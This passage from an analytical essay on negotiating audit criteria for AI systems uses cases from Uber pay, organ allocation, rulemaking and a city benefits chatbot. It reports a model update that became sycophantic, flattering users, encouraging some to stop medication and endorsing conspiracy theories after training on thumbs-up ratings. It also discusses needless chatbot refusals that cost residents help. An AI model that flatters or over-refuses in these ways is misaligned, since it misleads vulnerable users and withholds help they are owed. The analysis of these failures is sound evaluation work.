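Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, setting the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber could truthfully say that it still took 25% of the fare on average. But the median driver's share fell to 71%, and Uber took more than half the fare on some trips. Uber also tended to take a higher percentage of expensive fares, which doesn't show up in an average of percentages. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 out of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other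 costs, rose by 38% compared with 2020 to early 2022.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. The study can't prove that dynamic pricing was the cause, because demand and the number of drivers changed too. The drivers also volunteered, so they may have had more grievances than most of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK.

The law required Uber to release the data, but the audit could not make it change anyone's pay. Around the beginning of 2025, before the audit was published, Uber started showing drivers its average weekly cut, so the published findings can't have prompted the change. Uber calculates this figure in its own way and still doesn't disclose its cut of each trip. In the United States, rideshare drivers pooled their data through a tool described in *FairFare* (2025), and organisers used the results to influence the wording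 of a transparency law in Colorado. That change came from legislators rather than the platforms.

### Who gets the kidney

American kidney allocation is a case in which nobody can set aside the result of a negotiation. A computer ranks the patients waiting for each donated kidney, using a formula that a national transplant network adopts. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts the decade of argument behind the formula that took effect in December 2014.

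An early proposal would have ranked patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add. It was expected to add the most years in total, but it would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and others objected in public, and federal civil rights officials later raised the problem of age discrimination. The network settled on a compromise that offers the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and gives much more weight to waiting time when allocating the rest. The network also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to put them on the list.

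Federal regulations require the network to seek public comment on its policies and to reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for patients, donors and their families. After the board approved the formula, the network built it into the software that matches organs with patients. A hospital that disliked the compromise could not disregard the patients' input and keep using the old ranking.

Besides the meetings, Robinson credits the simulations that a separate contractor ran to show how each proposal would change who received kidneys. The network published the results, so people could argue about consequences instead of slogans. Robinson also credits the analysts who kept checking the formula after it came into use.

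The parties to the negotiation were still unequal. Surgeons and physicians hold about half the board seats, and patients well enough to travel to a public meeting between dialysis sessions are not typical. Ten years of debate also did not fix a serious problem. Many laboratories used an equation that gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function, which could delay when they started to accumulate waiting time. The network banned such equations for this purpose in 2022 and then made hospitals restore the lost time.

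For lungs, the network asked patients, professionals and the public to help set the weights. Participants compared goals in pairs, saying which mattered more and by how much. If they thought medical urgency was twice as important as survival after the transplant and four times as important as a short journey for the organ, the ratio would be 4:2:1, giving weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely so consistent, so analysts calculate the weights that fit them best.

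Small changes in these judgments can decide who gets the organ. Here are two invented patients, with scores out of 100.

| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Total with weights 4:2:1 | Total with weights 6:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| Patient B | 50 | 90 | 90 | 67.1 | 63.3 |

Patient B gets the lungs under the first set of weights and Patient A under the second. The exercise helped the public to choose the weights but didn't bind the network, whose committee also used simulations and its own judgment. The formula that took effect in March 2023 gave 25% each to urgency and expected survival, 10% to the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient, and the remaining 40% to children, past living donors and people who are hard to match. Only data from real transplants revealed, within months, that patients with blood type O were at a disadvantage,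 and the network changed the scoring that September.

### Regulations written by committee

US agencies usually draft a regulation themselves and then invite comments. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can instead ask a committee representing the affected interests to agree on a draft. The committee normally has at most 25 members, including someone from the agency, and every interest must agree unless the members choose another definition of consensus. The agency then bases its proposal on the agreed text, as far as the law permits, and must still take public comments before issuing the regulation.

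Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), concentrating on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's negotiated rules took an average of about 2.8 years, compared with 3 years for ordinary ones. Opponents went to court over 50% of the negotiated rules (six of 12), compared with 26% of the agency's significant rules overall. Coglianese thought that negotiation could create new disputes, for example over who should take part and whether the final rule matched the agreement.

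Philip Harter, who helped develop negotiated rulemaking, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He objected that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and had counted cases in which the committee never reached a real consensus or the agency departed from it. By Harter's count, negotiation saved about a third of the time. He also argued that the lawsuits were mostly narrow or came from people outside the agreement. Coglianese answered in 2001 that Harter was leaving out the disappointing cases. Coglianese's argument seems stronger for an agency deciding whether to negotiate, because the agency can't know in advance whether the talks will succeed. Harter's figures are more useful for judging what a successful agreement achieves.

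The sample is too small to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules were challenged in court at the ordinary rate of 26%, six or more out of 12 would still be challenged about 6% of the time. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But the results are strong evidence against the hope that negotiation would nearly eliminate litigation.

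Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) compared eight negotiated EPA rules with six ordinary ones and found that participants in the negotiations were more satisfied with the rule and had learned more, though taking part cost them more. Guba and Lincoln would regard the learning as a success in itself, but stakeholders who had given up many evenings to negotiate criteria might also want operators to act on them.

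Even here the agreement did not fully bind the operator. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), student loan servicers complained that the Department of Education had broken an official's promise to follow any consensus unless there were compelling reasons not to. The appeals court refused to enforce the promise. Judge Richard Posner wrote that it sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". This is a serious concern for AI audits too, because a rule that makes every agreement binding could give public authority to companies if they are the strongest parties in the negotiation.

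Lawsuits are also an ambiguous measure of failure. People sue over a regulation because it will force someone to do something. Nobody needed to sue Discord over its consultation, because it did not force anyone to do anything.

### What goes with real effect

Two features distinguish the cases in which outsiders changed something specific: the operator's approval process included a formal step for outsiders' views, and the operator gave reasons when it rejected a proposal. Access to data was not enough on its own, since Uber's drivers had a legal right to their data and the audit didn't change their pay. Independent funding was not enough either. Outsiders paid for much of the work in the two cases without a specific change, Discord and Uber, while the operators paid much of the cost in the other three. Independent funding may still affect what an audit can find, because Uber is unlikely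 to have paid for a study of its own cut.

| Case | Required step | Money and staff | Data | Reasons for rejection | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | None | Grants for ECNL, event costs from Discord | Discussions with engineers | None published | No specific change |
| Scan bikes | Board received residents' concerns | The city | Demonstrations and design options | Given to participants | Changes to storage, appearance and scanning |
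| Uber drivers | None | A university and a non-profit | Legal right to personal data | None required | No change in pay |
| Organ allocation | Public comment and a board vote | The network, with a separate contractor for simulations | National records | Published with policy decisions | A formula that hospitals must use |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Public comment before a final rule | Mainly the agency and the parties | Varies | Required for significant comments | Binding rules, sometimes different from the agreement |

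A required review gives the operator a reason to reply before it has spent all its money. Oakland's ordinance requires one, and the council there added conditions to a camera contract even while overruling its advisory commission. The review achieves little if the reviewers have no facts of their own. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map a Dutch welfare system. Together they identified hazards that the city's public register did not reveal, including people's inability to contest wrong decisions. Unlike civil society groups, municipal ombudsmen in the Netherlands can make a city cooperate with their investigations. Recruiting an ombudsman may therefore help a negotiated audit more than holding another workshop.

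Giving written reasons takes an operator very little effort. The operator can still reject a criterion, but written reasons make it harder to record "reopen the advice desk" as a vague concern about access. A court, a council or a journalist can also check them.

These cases are weak evidence that binding procedures make operators act on negotiated criteria. The table has only five cases, and they differ in almost every other way. The transplant network makes no profit from giving a kidney to one patient instead of another, while every extra pound for Uber's drivers has to come from Uber or its passengers. Binding procedures may also result from influence more than they create it, since groups strong enough to win a legal right to be heard might have got their way without one. Several of the effects are reported only by the people who organised the participation.

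The scan bikes don't fit the pattern very well, because the city made changes that it could have refused. Most of them, such as stickers and different scanning times, were probably easy to make. Willing operators may well accept easy criteria without compulsion, and formal duties may matter only when a criterion would cost operators money, delay them or reduce their control. A city with 20 AI projects could test this by drawing lots to decide which ten must answer residents' criteria in writing before approval. A year later, someone the city doesn't employ could count how many of the harder criteria the city had met in each group.

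## Does the method carry over to chatbots and other general-purpose models?

Amsterdam's scan bikes had one task on a known set of streets, so the city could work out whom they affected. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one task or place. People may also use the model behind the city's benefits chatbot for marking essays, drafting a landlord's letters or companionship, and an audit of the model itself would have to cover all of these uses.

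### What changes when behaviour is open-ended

An evaluator following Guba and Lincoln's method would never finish identifying the stakeholders of a general-purpose chatbot. They include the tenant who receives a letter a landlord wrote with the chatbot, and the sister of a lonely man who talks to it. Even if the evaluator found every stakeholder, nobody could say which people a representative of "users" spoke for.

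Many chatbots also give different people different answers because they remember earlier conversations and accept standing instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document covers the model but not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. An auditor who tests the model without these features could therefore miss what a customer gets.

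She could put the same questions to the chatbot through 50 invented user profiles. If it answers correctly every time for 48 of them and half the time for the other two, its average accuracy is 98%, so she would need a criterion for the worst-served profile as well as the average. The parties would also have to agree on what may vary between users. OpenAI lets its models adapt their tone to unspoken cues but wants them to depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed. Claimants would presumably want a stricter rule for the savings limit, with the chatbot giving the same figure whatever the user asks for.

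Grading is harder too, because a grader has to apply the criterion to free text. Suppose the parties agree on this criterion: "The answer tells the resident to get advice if her case is complicated." A resident asks whether she can claim housing benefit with a lodger in her spare room. The chatbot explains the usual rule, then adds that circumstances vary and she may wish to seek advice. One grader passes the answer because it mentions advice, while another fails it because it doesn't tell her that the lodger is the complication, or whom to call.

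If 90 of 100 answers contain the general remark, and 55 of those also name the complication and an adviser, the chatbot scores 90% with the first grader and 55% with the second. With a threshold of 80%, it passes only with the first. The parties could rewrite the item to list lodgers, savings and shared custody, and to require the advice line's number, but the item then wouldn't cover any complication they hadn't listed. Marking about 30 answers together before the audit would probably help more, since the claimants could explain which reading they meant.

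### What happened when developers asked the public

The closest attempts to apply the method to a whole model are exercises in which developers asked the public how the model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise built around example conversations. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published and analysed the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written.

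| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | *CoVal*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, all able to read English | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people in a follow-up |
| Task | Vote on statements and propose new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain the ranking | Rate criteria from −10 to 10 and write new ones |
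| Main disagreements | Whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty | Among participants, which answers were best; between participants and the Model Spec, politics, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories | Whether to take a stance or stay balanced, and whether to refuse or engage |
| What the company adopted | A research model trained on the public's constitution, and later a principle on disability for its commercial models | Some changes to the Model Spec, including clearer wording on political content | A public dataset, with no reported change to a product |

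All three exercises pooled separate opinions. Anthropic's participants could at least vote on one another's statements, but nobody in *CoVal* saw the criteria other people had written. A negotiation requires people to answer those who disagree with them, and to give something up or explain why they won't.

Pooling ratings can hide disagreement, as the scoring in *CoVal* shows. One version of the score multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average gets a weight of 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single participant writes and rates at 10 gets a weight of 10. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight others rate it at −10, the average is zero and the criterion drops out of the score, even though negotiators would have to spend most of their time on it.

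For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per prompt, which makes it easier to use but leaves out the disagreement without resolving it. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

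Their examples also show how much scores depend on the grader. In one, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5-Chat received credit for meeting it, although its published answer leaves a blank for the family's belief and mainly recommends kindness and respect. A stricter grader could reasonably have denied that credit.

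Hitzig and colleagues tested the pooled criteria on new answers to 140 prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the comparisons. A developer can therefore use the criteria to get a rough idea of what a crowd likes, but they are a poor guide to what any one member would accept.

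OpenAI reports that participants agreed with its existing Model Spec about 80% of the time. Participants ranked answers without being asked to read the document, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied the document to the same answers. That model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its interpretation of the rules closer to the participants' views.

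OpenAI then decided which proposals to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the exercise by the vendor OwnYourAI, reports that many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to particular people, and that a large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the proposal on political content and deferred the one on erotica. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) allows persuasive political content for a broad audience on any topic, but bars content designed to manipulate specific people or demographic groups. It still restricts erotica.

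OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. Someone who reads a single request for a persuasive letter can't see what would happen if a campaign asked for a million of them. But that is also a reason to give participants the missing information and ask them again, as Guba and Lincoln's method would require. Some might have changed their minds, and others might have suggested a limit that OpenAI hadn't considered. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, and it says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input.

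The process inside OpenAI is closer to negotiation. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that "real consensus is often possible", especially when staff write down the trade-offs precisely. This gives some support to the idea that precise criteria help people agree. But colleagues have a strong reason to reach a deal, and the public takes part only through comments and surveys.

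### Why users' approval can't replace negotiation

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is the best evidence that a developer still needs negotiators even when its users rate millions of answers. The company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

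Users' approval had contributed to the problem in two ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers, who had not been told to look for sycophancy, thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because the user results were favourable.

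People give a thumbs-up based on what they think of an answer just after reading it. Suppose 990 people show a chatbot their poems and ten tell it that they plan to stop taking their medication. A version that praises everyone gets a thumbs-up from 800 of the poets and all ten patients, so it scores 81%. A more honest version gets one from 750 poets and two patients, so it scores 75.2%. The eight extra thumbs-up from patients raise the flattering version's score, even though they are for the most dangerous answers in the sample.

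Negotiators could prevent this by giving medical answers their own threshold, so that high ratings for poems could not offset misleading answers to patients. They could also hear from doctors and relatives, who don't get to rate the answers. Still, a group that met in March 2025 might have missed sycophancy, as OpenAI's testers did. The ratings didn't reveal the problem, but users' complaints on social media exposed it within days.

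### Finding the criteria that nobody thought of

Dai and colleagues propose a systematic way to collect such complaints, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator pools the reports over time, looks for patterns and acts when they meet a stated condition. The researchers think the sycophancy complaints worked partly because likes and reposts pooled them, and because screenshots of flattery are funny. A fault that affects few people or looks dull in a screenshot may never get that attention.

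American vaccine monitoring shows the value of pooling reports. Doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination, and later analysis of pooled reports suggested that the elevated risk was limited to younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Researchers have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analyzing them together. A city that answered every complaint about its chatbot but never analyzed them together could also miss a pattern.

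The scheme could also add criteria to a negotiation. Suppose 20,000 English-speaking residents use the chatbot and send 40 reports, while 1,000 Somali-speaking residents send six. Somali speakers then report problems at three times the rate, 6 per 1,000 users against 2. If they also report only half as many of the problems they meet as English speakers do, the real gap is sixfold. If a campaign has urged them to complain, the reported gap could instead overstate the real one. The reports justify a test in Somali and give the parties a reason to set a threshold for it, though they don't prove that the chatbot serves Somali speakers worse.

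Researchers have tried parts of this. In one study, a hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments. The researchers grouped the comments afterwards and found types of error that could affect patient safety. A likely criterion, which few people would think of in advance, is that the notes must give the right timing for scheduled medicines. But the clinicians did the reporting, so patients who never saw the notes could not flag mistakes. Dai and some of her co-authors have also developed a statistical test that checks incoming reports for groups that suffer disproportionate harm. It relies on an assumption about how much reporting rates can differ between groups.

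The complete scheme, which pools reports continuously and has a trigger for action, remains a proposal for AI. Dai and colleagues say that such schemes are not in mainstream use and acknowledge that organised groups could flood them with misleading reports. They add that a developer running its own scheme could ignore or hide the findings, and that an outside organisation running one might run out of money.

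### Auditing one deployment at a time

Many of these difficulties are smaller when the audit covers only one deployment. The city can list the main groups its benefits chatbot affects, look up the rules the chatbot should apply, and compare it with the advice desk it replaced. Two methods published in 2026 by overlapping groups of researchers start from this kind of setting.

*CIRCLE* has six stages, each of which produces a document that the next stage uses. In its example, teachers, school leaders and communities worry that a classroom chatbot will do people's thinking for them. Evaluators call this over-reliance and define it as teachers and students deferring their own decisions and judgments to the chatbot. They then choose something to observe, such as how often a teacher checks that an AI-written quiz covers what the class is supposed to learn. Next, they run automated tests and trials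 with varied users, and people at the school help interpret the results. Later monitoring can lead the evaluators to revise the concepts and metrics.

A school could turn this into a criterion by requiring teachers to check at least 95% of the quizzes. Parents might object that a teacher can "check" a quiz in five seconds, so the parties would need to agree on what counts as checking. *CIRCLE* also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their responses extra weight in the analysis. This improves on thumbs-up ratings, which leave out non-users.

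Context specification is the first of the six stages, and *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* develops it in more detail. Its hypothetical case is a railway operator with 1,000 employees that wants AI to rank applicants for control-room jobs and a chatbot to discuss them with HR staff. Someone asks whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers, and the evaluators classify that as an accountability question. Someone else fears that staff will lose skills by relying on the tool. The evaluators note that staff under time pressure may trust the top of the list, so the evaluators need to know how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records those overrides.

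This information goes into a "context brief", which names the concepts and possible indicators but doesn't set final metrics. The sample brief lists HR staff, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders. It leaves out job applicants, though they appear among the affected groups elsewhere in the example. The sample is short, but it shows how easily the people being decided about can be dropped between one document and the next.

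*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* also suggests that a language model could offer a lightweight way to gather views when evaluators can't easily reach stakeholders. It adds that evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only through direct contact. Using a model this way is a bigger problem in negotiation, because a model that predicts what stakeholders would say can't refuse a deal on their behalf.

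Neither method includes a procedure for settling conflicts between groups, so the city would still need something like Guba and Lincoln's circles. Both are also proposals illustrated with invented cases. *CIRCLE* warns that the work is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and the paper on context specification calls for trials in real deployments.

### What local criteria cost

If 40 cities buy the same chatbot and each sets its own criteria, they could still end up with 40 incompatible scores. Auditors can test every model against a published specification, but that may not solve the problem. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed such specifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution for its models, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. If each model is scored against its own developer's specification, the five-point gap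 doesn't show which behaves better, because a developer can raise its score by promising less.

The cities could share part of the audit. They might agree on 300 questions about national benefit rules, and each could add 100 about its own services and the problems its residents raise. If a chatbot gets 96% of the shared questions right and 80% of the local ones, buyers can compare the 96% with other cities' results, and claimants can see that the local advice is poor. The combined score of 92% would hide the difference, so the city should publish both figures. *CIRCLE* similarly aims to provide common concepts and metrics that evaluators can use at different sites.

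Local fit seems to matter more than comparability when the harm depends on the setting, as it does with the closed advice desk. Comparability matters more for faults the model has in every setting, such as inventing rules. A city can limit the topics its chatbot covers or change supplier, but it can't retrain the model. If 40 cities found the same fault on the same questions, the supplier would have more reason to fix it.

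Auditing by deployment also misses people who use a chatbot directly. Someone who talks to ChatGPT at home about stopping her medication is not using a city's or a school's system, and the developer is also the operator. The sycophancy episode happened in this kind of use. The best available substitute is probably to negotiate success criteria for one type of conversation at a time, for example with patients, relatives and doctors for medical advice. That would keep the number of parties manageable, though it would leave some out.

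### What an update reopens

A negotiated criterion can go out of date quickly. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. Guba and Lincoln expect an evaluation to start again with its unresolved issues, but 72 people can't return to their circles every time a supplier changes something, so most updates should need only a new test.

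| Change to the city's chatbot | What to test or mark again | What to renegotiate |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model but the tasks stay the same | All the agreed questions | Nothing, unless new kinds of error appear |
| The chatbot gains memory | The same questions through different user profiles | Which parts of an answer may vary between people |
| The chatbot can submit a claim for a resident | Practice claims with invented details | Who must confirm a claim, and how many errors to tolerate |
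| The council reopens or closes the advice desk | Handovers to a caseworker | How many wrong answers are tolerable, given the alternative |
| The auditor changes the model that grades the answers | Old answers that people have already marked | Nothing, if the new grader agrees with them closely enough |
| Residents' reports reveal a new harm | A sample of the conversations involved | A new criterion, and its priority |

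The change of grader is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI found that the results of its automated comparison with the Model Spec could vary with the model that did the ranking. If an auditor swaps the grading model, the chatbot's score can rise even if its answers stay the same.

The contract should also state which criterion applies while the parties are still negotiating. If an update cancelled the old criterion, a supplier could escape any threshold by releasing a new version. If the old criterion stays in force and the city can't switch to the new version until it passes, delay hurts the supplier instead. The supplier would have to give notice of every update, and the city would need an exception for urgent security fixes, with a deadline for testing them afterwards.

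The parties also need to decide how large a fall in the score reopens the talks. On 300 questions, a drop from 96% to 94% means six more wrong answers, which could happen by chance if the chatbot words its answers differently each time. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 12 monthly updates is about 46%. But if the auditor compares each version only with the previous one, the score could slip by a point a month without anyone objecting, so the auditor should compare every version with the agreed threshold.

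## When a negotiated criterion meets a fixed safety limit

The negotiated threshold that an auditor checks after each update may not be the only one that applies. Suppose the city's claimants, caseworkers and managers agree to tolerate dangerous failures in 0.9% of the chatbot's conversations, but a regulator allows only 0.5%. A dangerous failure is an answer that could leave a resident without money for food or rent, such as advice to withdraw a valid claim. Supporters of negotiation would point out that the parties know the chatbot and are affected by its mistakes. Defenders of fixed criteria would reply that a limit has little effect if the people it binds can agree to exceed it.

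### Four different conflicts

The parties may want something looser than the limit, and not always for bad reasons. Claimants could prefer a chatbot that attempts hard questions at midnight to a safer one that tells them to ring in the morning. Sometimes the law leaves no room for this. Parents and teachers might agree to try software that infers pupils' emotions in class, but the EU AI Act generally prohibits it, as Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*

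The parties may also want a stricter limit. This is easier if they all agree, because any version of the chatbot that meets a 0.2% limit also meets a 0.5% limit.

The case is harder when meeting the limit worsens something the parties value. The supplier could reduce dangerous failures by making the chatbot refuse every question about savings, but then residents with simple savings questions would get no help.

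Some people object to the system even if it stays within the limit. When Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop Smart Check, a lower error rate would not have answered its objection. Others may accept the system but think the limit covers the wrong thing. For instance, it might cover incorrect answers but not what the supplier does with residents' questions.

### Limits first, then the negotiated score

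One way to combine negotiated and fixed criteria is to apply the fixed limits first and rule out any version that breaks one. The parties then negotiate how to rank the versions that pass. They may tighten a limit but not loosen it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar division, in which organisations set criteria for whether a risk is acceptable separately from criteria for choosing between options.

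As a formula, the combined position is:

choose the version v with the highest S(v), subject to hᵢ(v) ≤ min(Lᵢ, Nᵢ) for every harm i

S(v) is the version's score on the negotiated criteria, and hᵢ(v) is the rate at which it causes a particular harm. Lᵢ is the fixed limit for that harm, and Nᵢ is the negotiated limit, if any. "Min" means the smaller of the two, so a negotiated limit of 0.2% replaces a fixed limit of 0.5%, but a negotiated limit of 0.9% has no effect.

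Suppose the supplier offers three versions, and the parties score each out of 100 for correct, clear and prompt answers. The score leaves out dangerous failures, which have their own limit. Version A scores 82 and fails dangerously in 0.9% of conversations. B scores 76 and fails dangerously in 0.4%, and C scores 64 and fails dangerously in 0.1%.

| Limit on dangerous failures | Versions that pass | Version chosen |
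|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | A |
| 0.5%, set by the regulator | B and C | B |
| 0.2%, negotiated by the parties | C | C |

The parties could instead subtract a set number of points for each percentage point of dangerous failures. A scores 6 points more than B but fails 0.5 percentage points more often, so A wins unless the penalty is more than 12 points per percentage point. C beats B only if the penalty is more than 40. Negotiators who choose the 0.2% limit are therefore acting as if one percentage point of dangerous failures outweighed more than 40 points of everything else they wanted, and they should know this before they sign.

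A penalty also lets a supplier make up for harm with good service. Suppose the parties settle on a penalty of 15 points per percentage point, which makes B the winner with 70. The supplier then offers version D, which scores 95 before the penalty but fails dangerously in 1.4% of conversations. D wins with 95 − 21 = 74, although it fails dangerously more than three times as often as B. A 0.5% limit would exclude D regardless of its score.

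But a fixed limit can be arbitrary for systems close to it. A version that scored 95 and failed dangerously in 0.51% of conversations would lose to B, even though it had only 11 more dangerous failures per 10,000 conversations. Some residents might reasonably object to losing 19 points' worth of service for that difference. The best defence is that any limit produces cases like this, and if a regulator makes an exception for 0.51%, a supplier at 0.53% will soon ask for one too.

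### What it costs to test a stricter limit

An auditor can't observe a chatbot's true failure rate, only the failures in a sample. If she sees none in n conversations, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. That takes about 600 conversations for a 0.5% limit and about 1,500 for a 0.2% limit. If a benefits adviser takes five minutes to mark each conversation, the tighter limit raises the marking time from 50 hours to 125.

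These figures are minimums, sufficient only if no failures occur. B meets the 0.5% limit, but it has only about a 9% chance of getting through 600 conversations without a dangerous failure. C has about a 22% chance of getting through 1,500. The auditor would need about 29,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of showing that B's rate is below 0.5%, and about 10,000 to have the same chance of showing that C's is below 0.2%. C needs fewer because its true rate is only half its limit. A supplier can therefore pass with fewer test conversations by aiming well below the limit.

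The auditor could cut the cost by passing any version whose observed rate is below 0.5% in 600 conversations. But A would then pass about 9% of the time, and B would fail about 43% of the time. The parties need to decide in advance whether the supplier or the residents bear the risk of a wrong verdict.

Counting also doesn't work for very rare harms. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can observe three billion flight-hours without such a failure before approving an aircraft, so engineers have to estimate the risk in other ways.

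In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. They consider it more principled than the capability thresholds that frontier developers mostly use. Ziosi and colleagues call capability thresholds a proxy for risk and find them poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights. A risk threshold fits a benefits chatbot, whose failures an auditor can count, better than it fits a model that might help someone build a weapon.

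### Tolerable risk in British safety regulation

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has combined limits with trade-offs since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which defines tolerating a risk as being willing to live with it for some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it is.

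HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to other industries.

| A person's annual risk of death from an activity | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
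| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, usually with no further action unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

At the top of the risk scale, HSE starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below the limits, it mainly compares a safety measure's benefits with its cost, and it can deliberately weight that comparison in favour of safety.

This exposes a flaw in the combined position as stated so far. Suppose the supplier can modify B so that it scores 75 and fails dangerously in 0.2% of conversations. Under a 0.5% limit both versions pass and the original wins by a point, even though the modification would halve the dangerous failures. HSE would expect the supplier to make the change. The parties could make the modified version win by keeping the limit and also penalising failure rates below it by more than 5 points per percentage point.

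HSE's limits also protect individuals, which a limit on the average may not do. Suppose 10% of the chatbot's conversations concern shared housing and all of B's dangerous failures occur in those conversations. The overall rate is 0.4%, but the rate for those residents is 4%. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depended on which workers the plant counted, such as whether it included contractors. A city could similarly lower its chatbot's average failure rate by counting thousands of questions about opening hours. A limit for each group would prevent this, but the auditor would need at least 600 conversations per group.

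The numbers came partly from observation. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and some smaller groups, such as divers, faced more. It set the limit for the public at a tenth of that, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This method treats doing dangerous work as accepting the danger, but some workers may simply have needed the money. It would be even harder to use for AI, because people have had little time to show which risks they will put up with.

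HSE's limits are also less rigid than those in the combined position. HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says that setting the boundaries involves "much deliberation and negotiation". British practice is therefore a good precedent for putting limits before trade-offs, but a weaker one for never loosening them. In June 2025 HSE said it was republishing the framework online without intending to change its principles.

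### When a stricter limit does more harm

Letting the parties tighten a limit but not loosen it is safe only if the limit covers every serious harm. The invented count below for the three versions assumes that each dangerous failure seriously harms one resident, and that one in 20 residents whom the chatbot needlessly refuses to help gives up a valid claim.

| Per 10,000 conversations | A | B | C |
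|---|---|---|---|
| Residents harmed by a dangerous failure | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Needless refusals | 300 | 700 | 1,800 |
| Residents who give up a valid claim after a refusal | 15 | 35 | 90 |
| Residents harmed either way | 105 | 75 | 100 |

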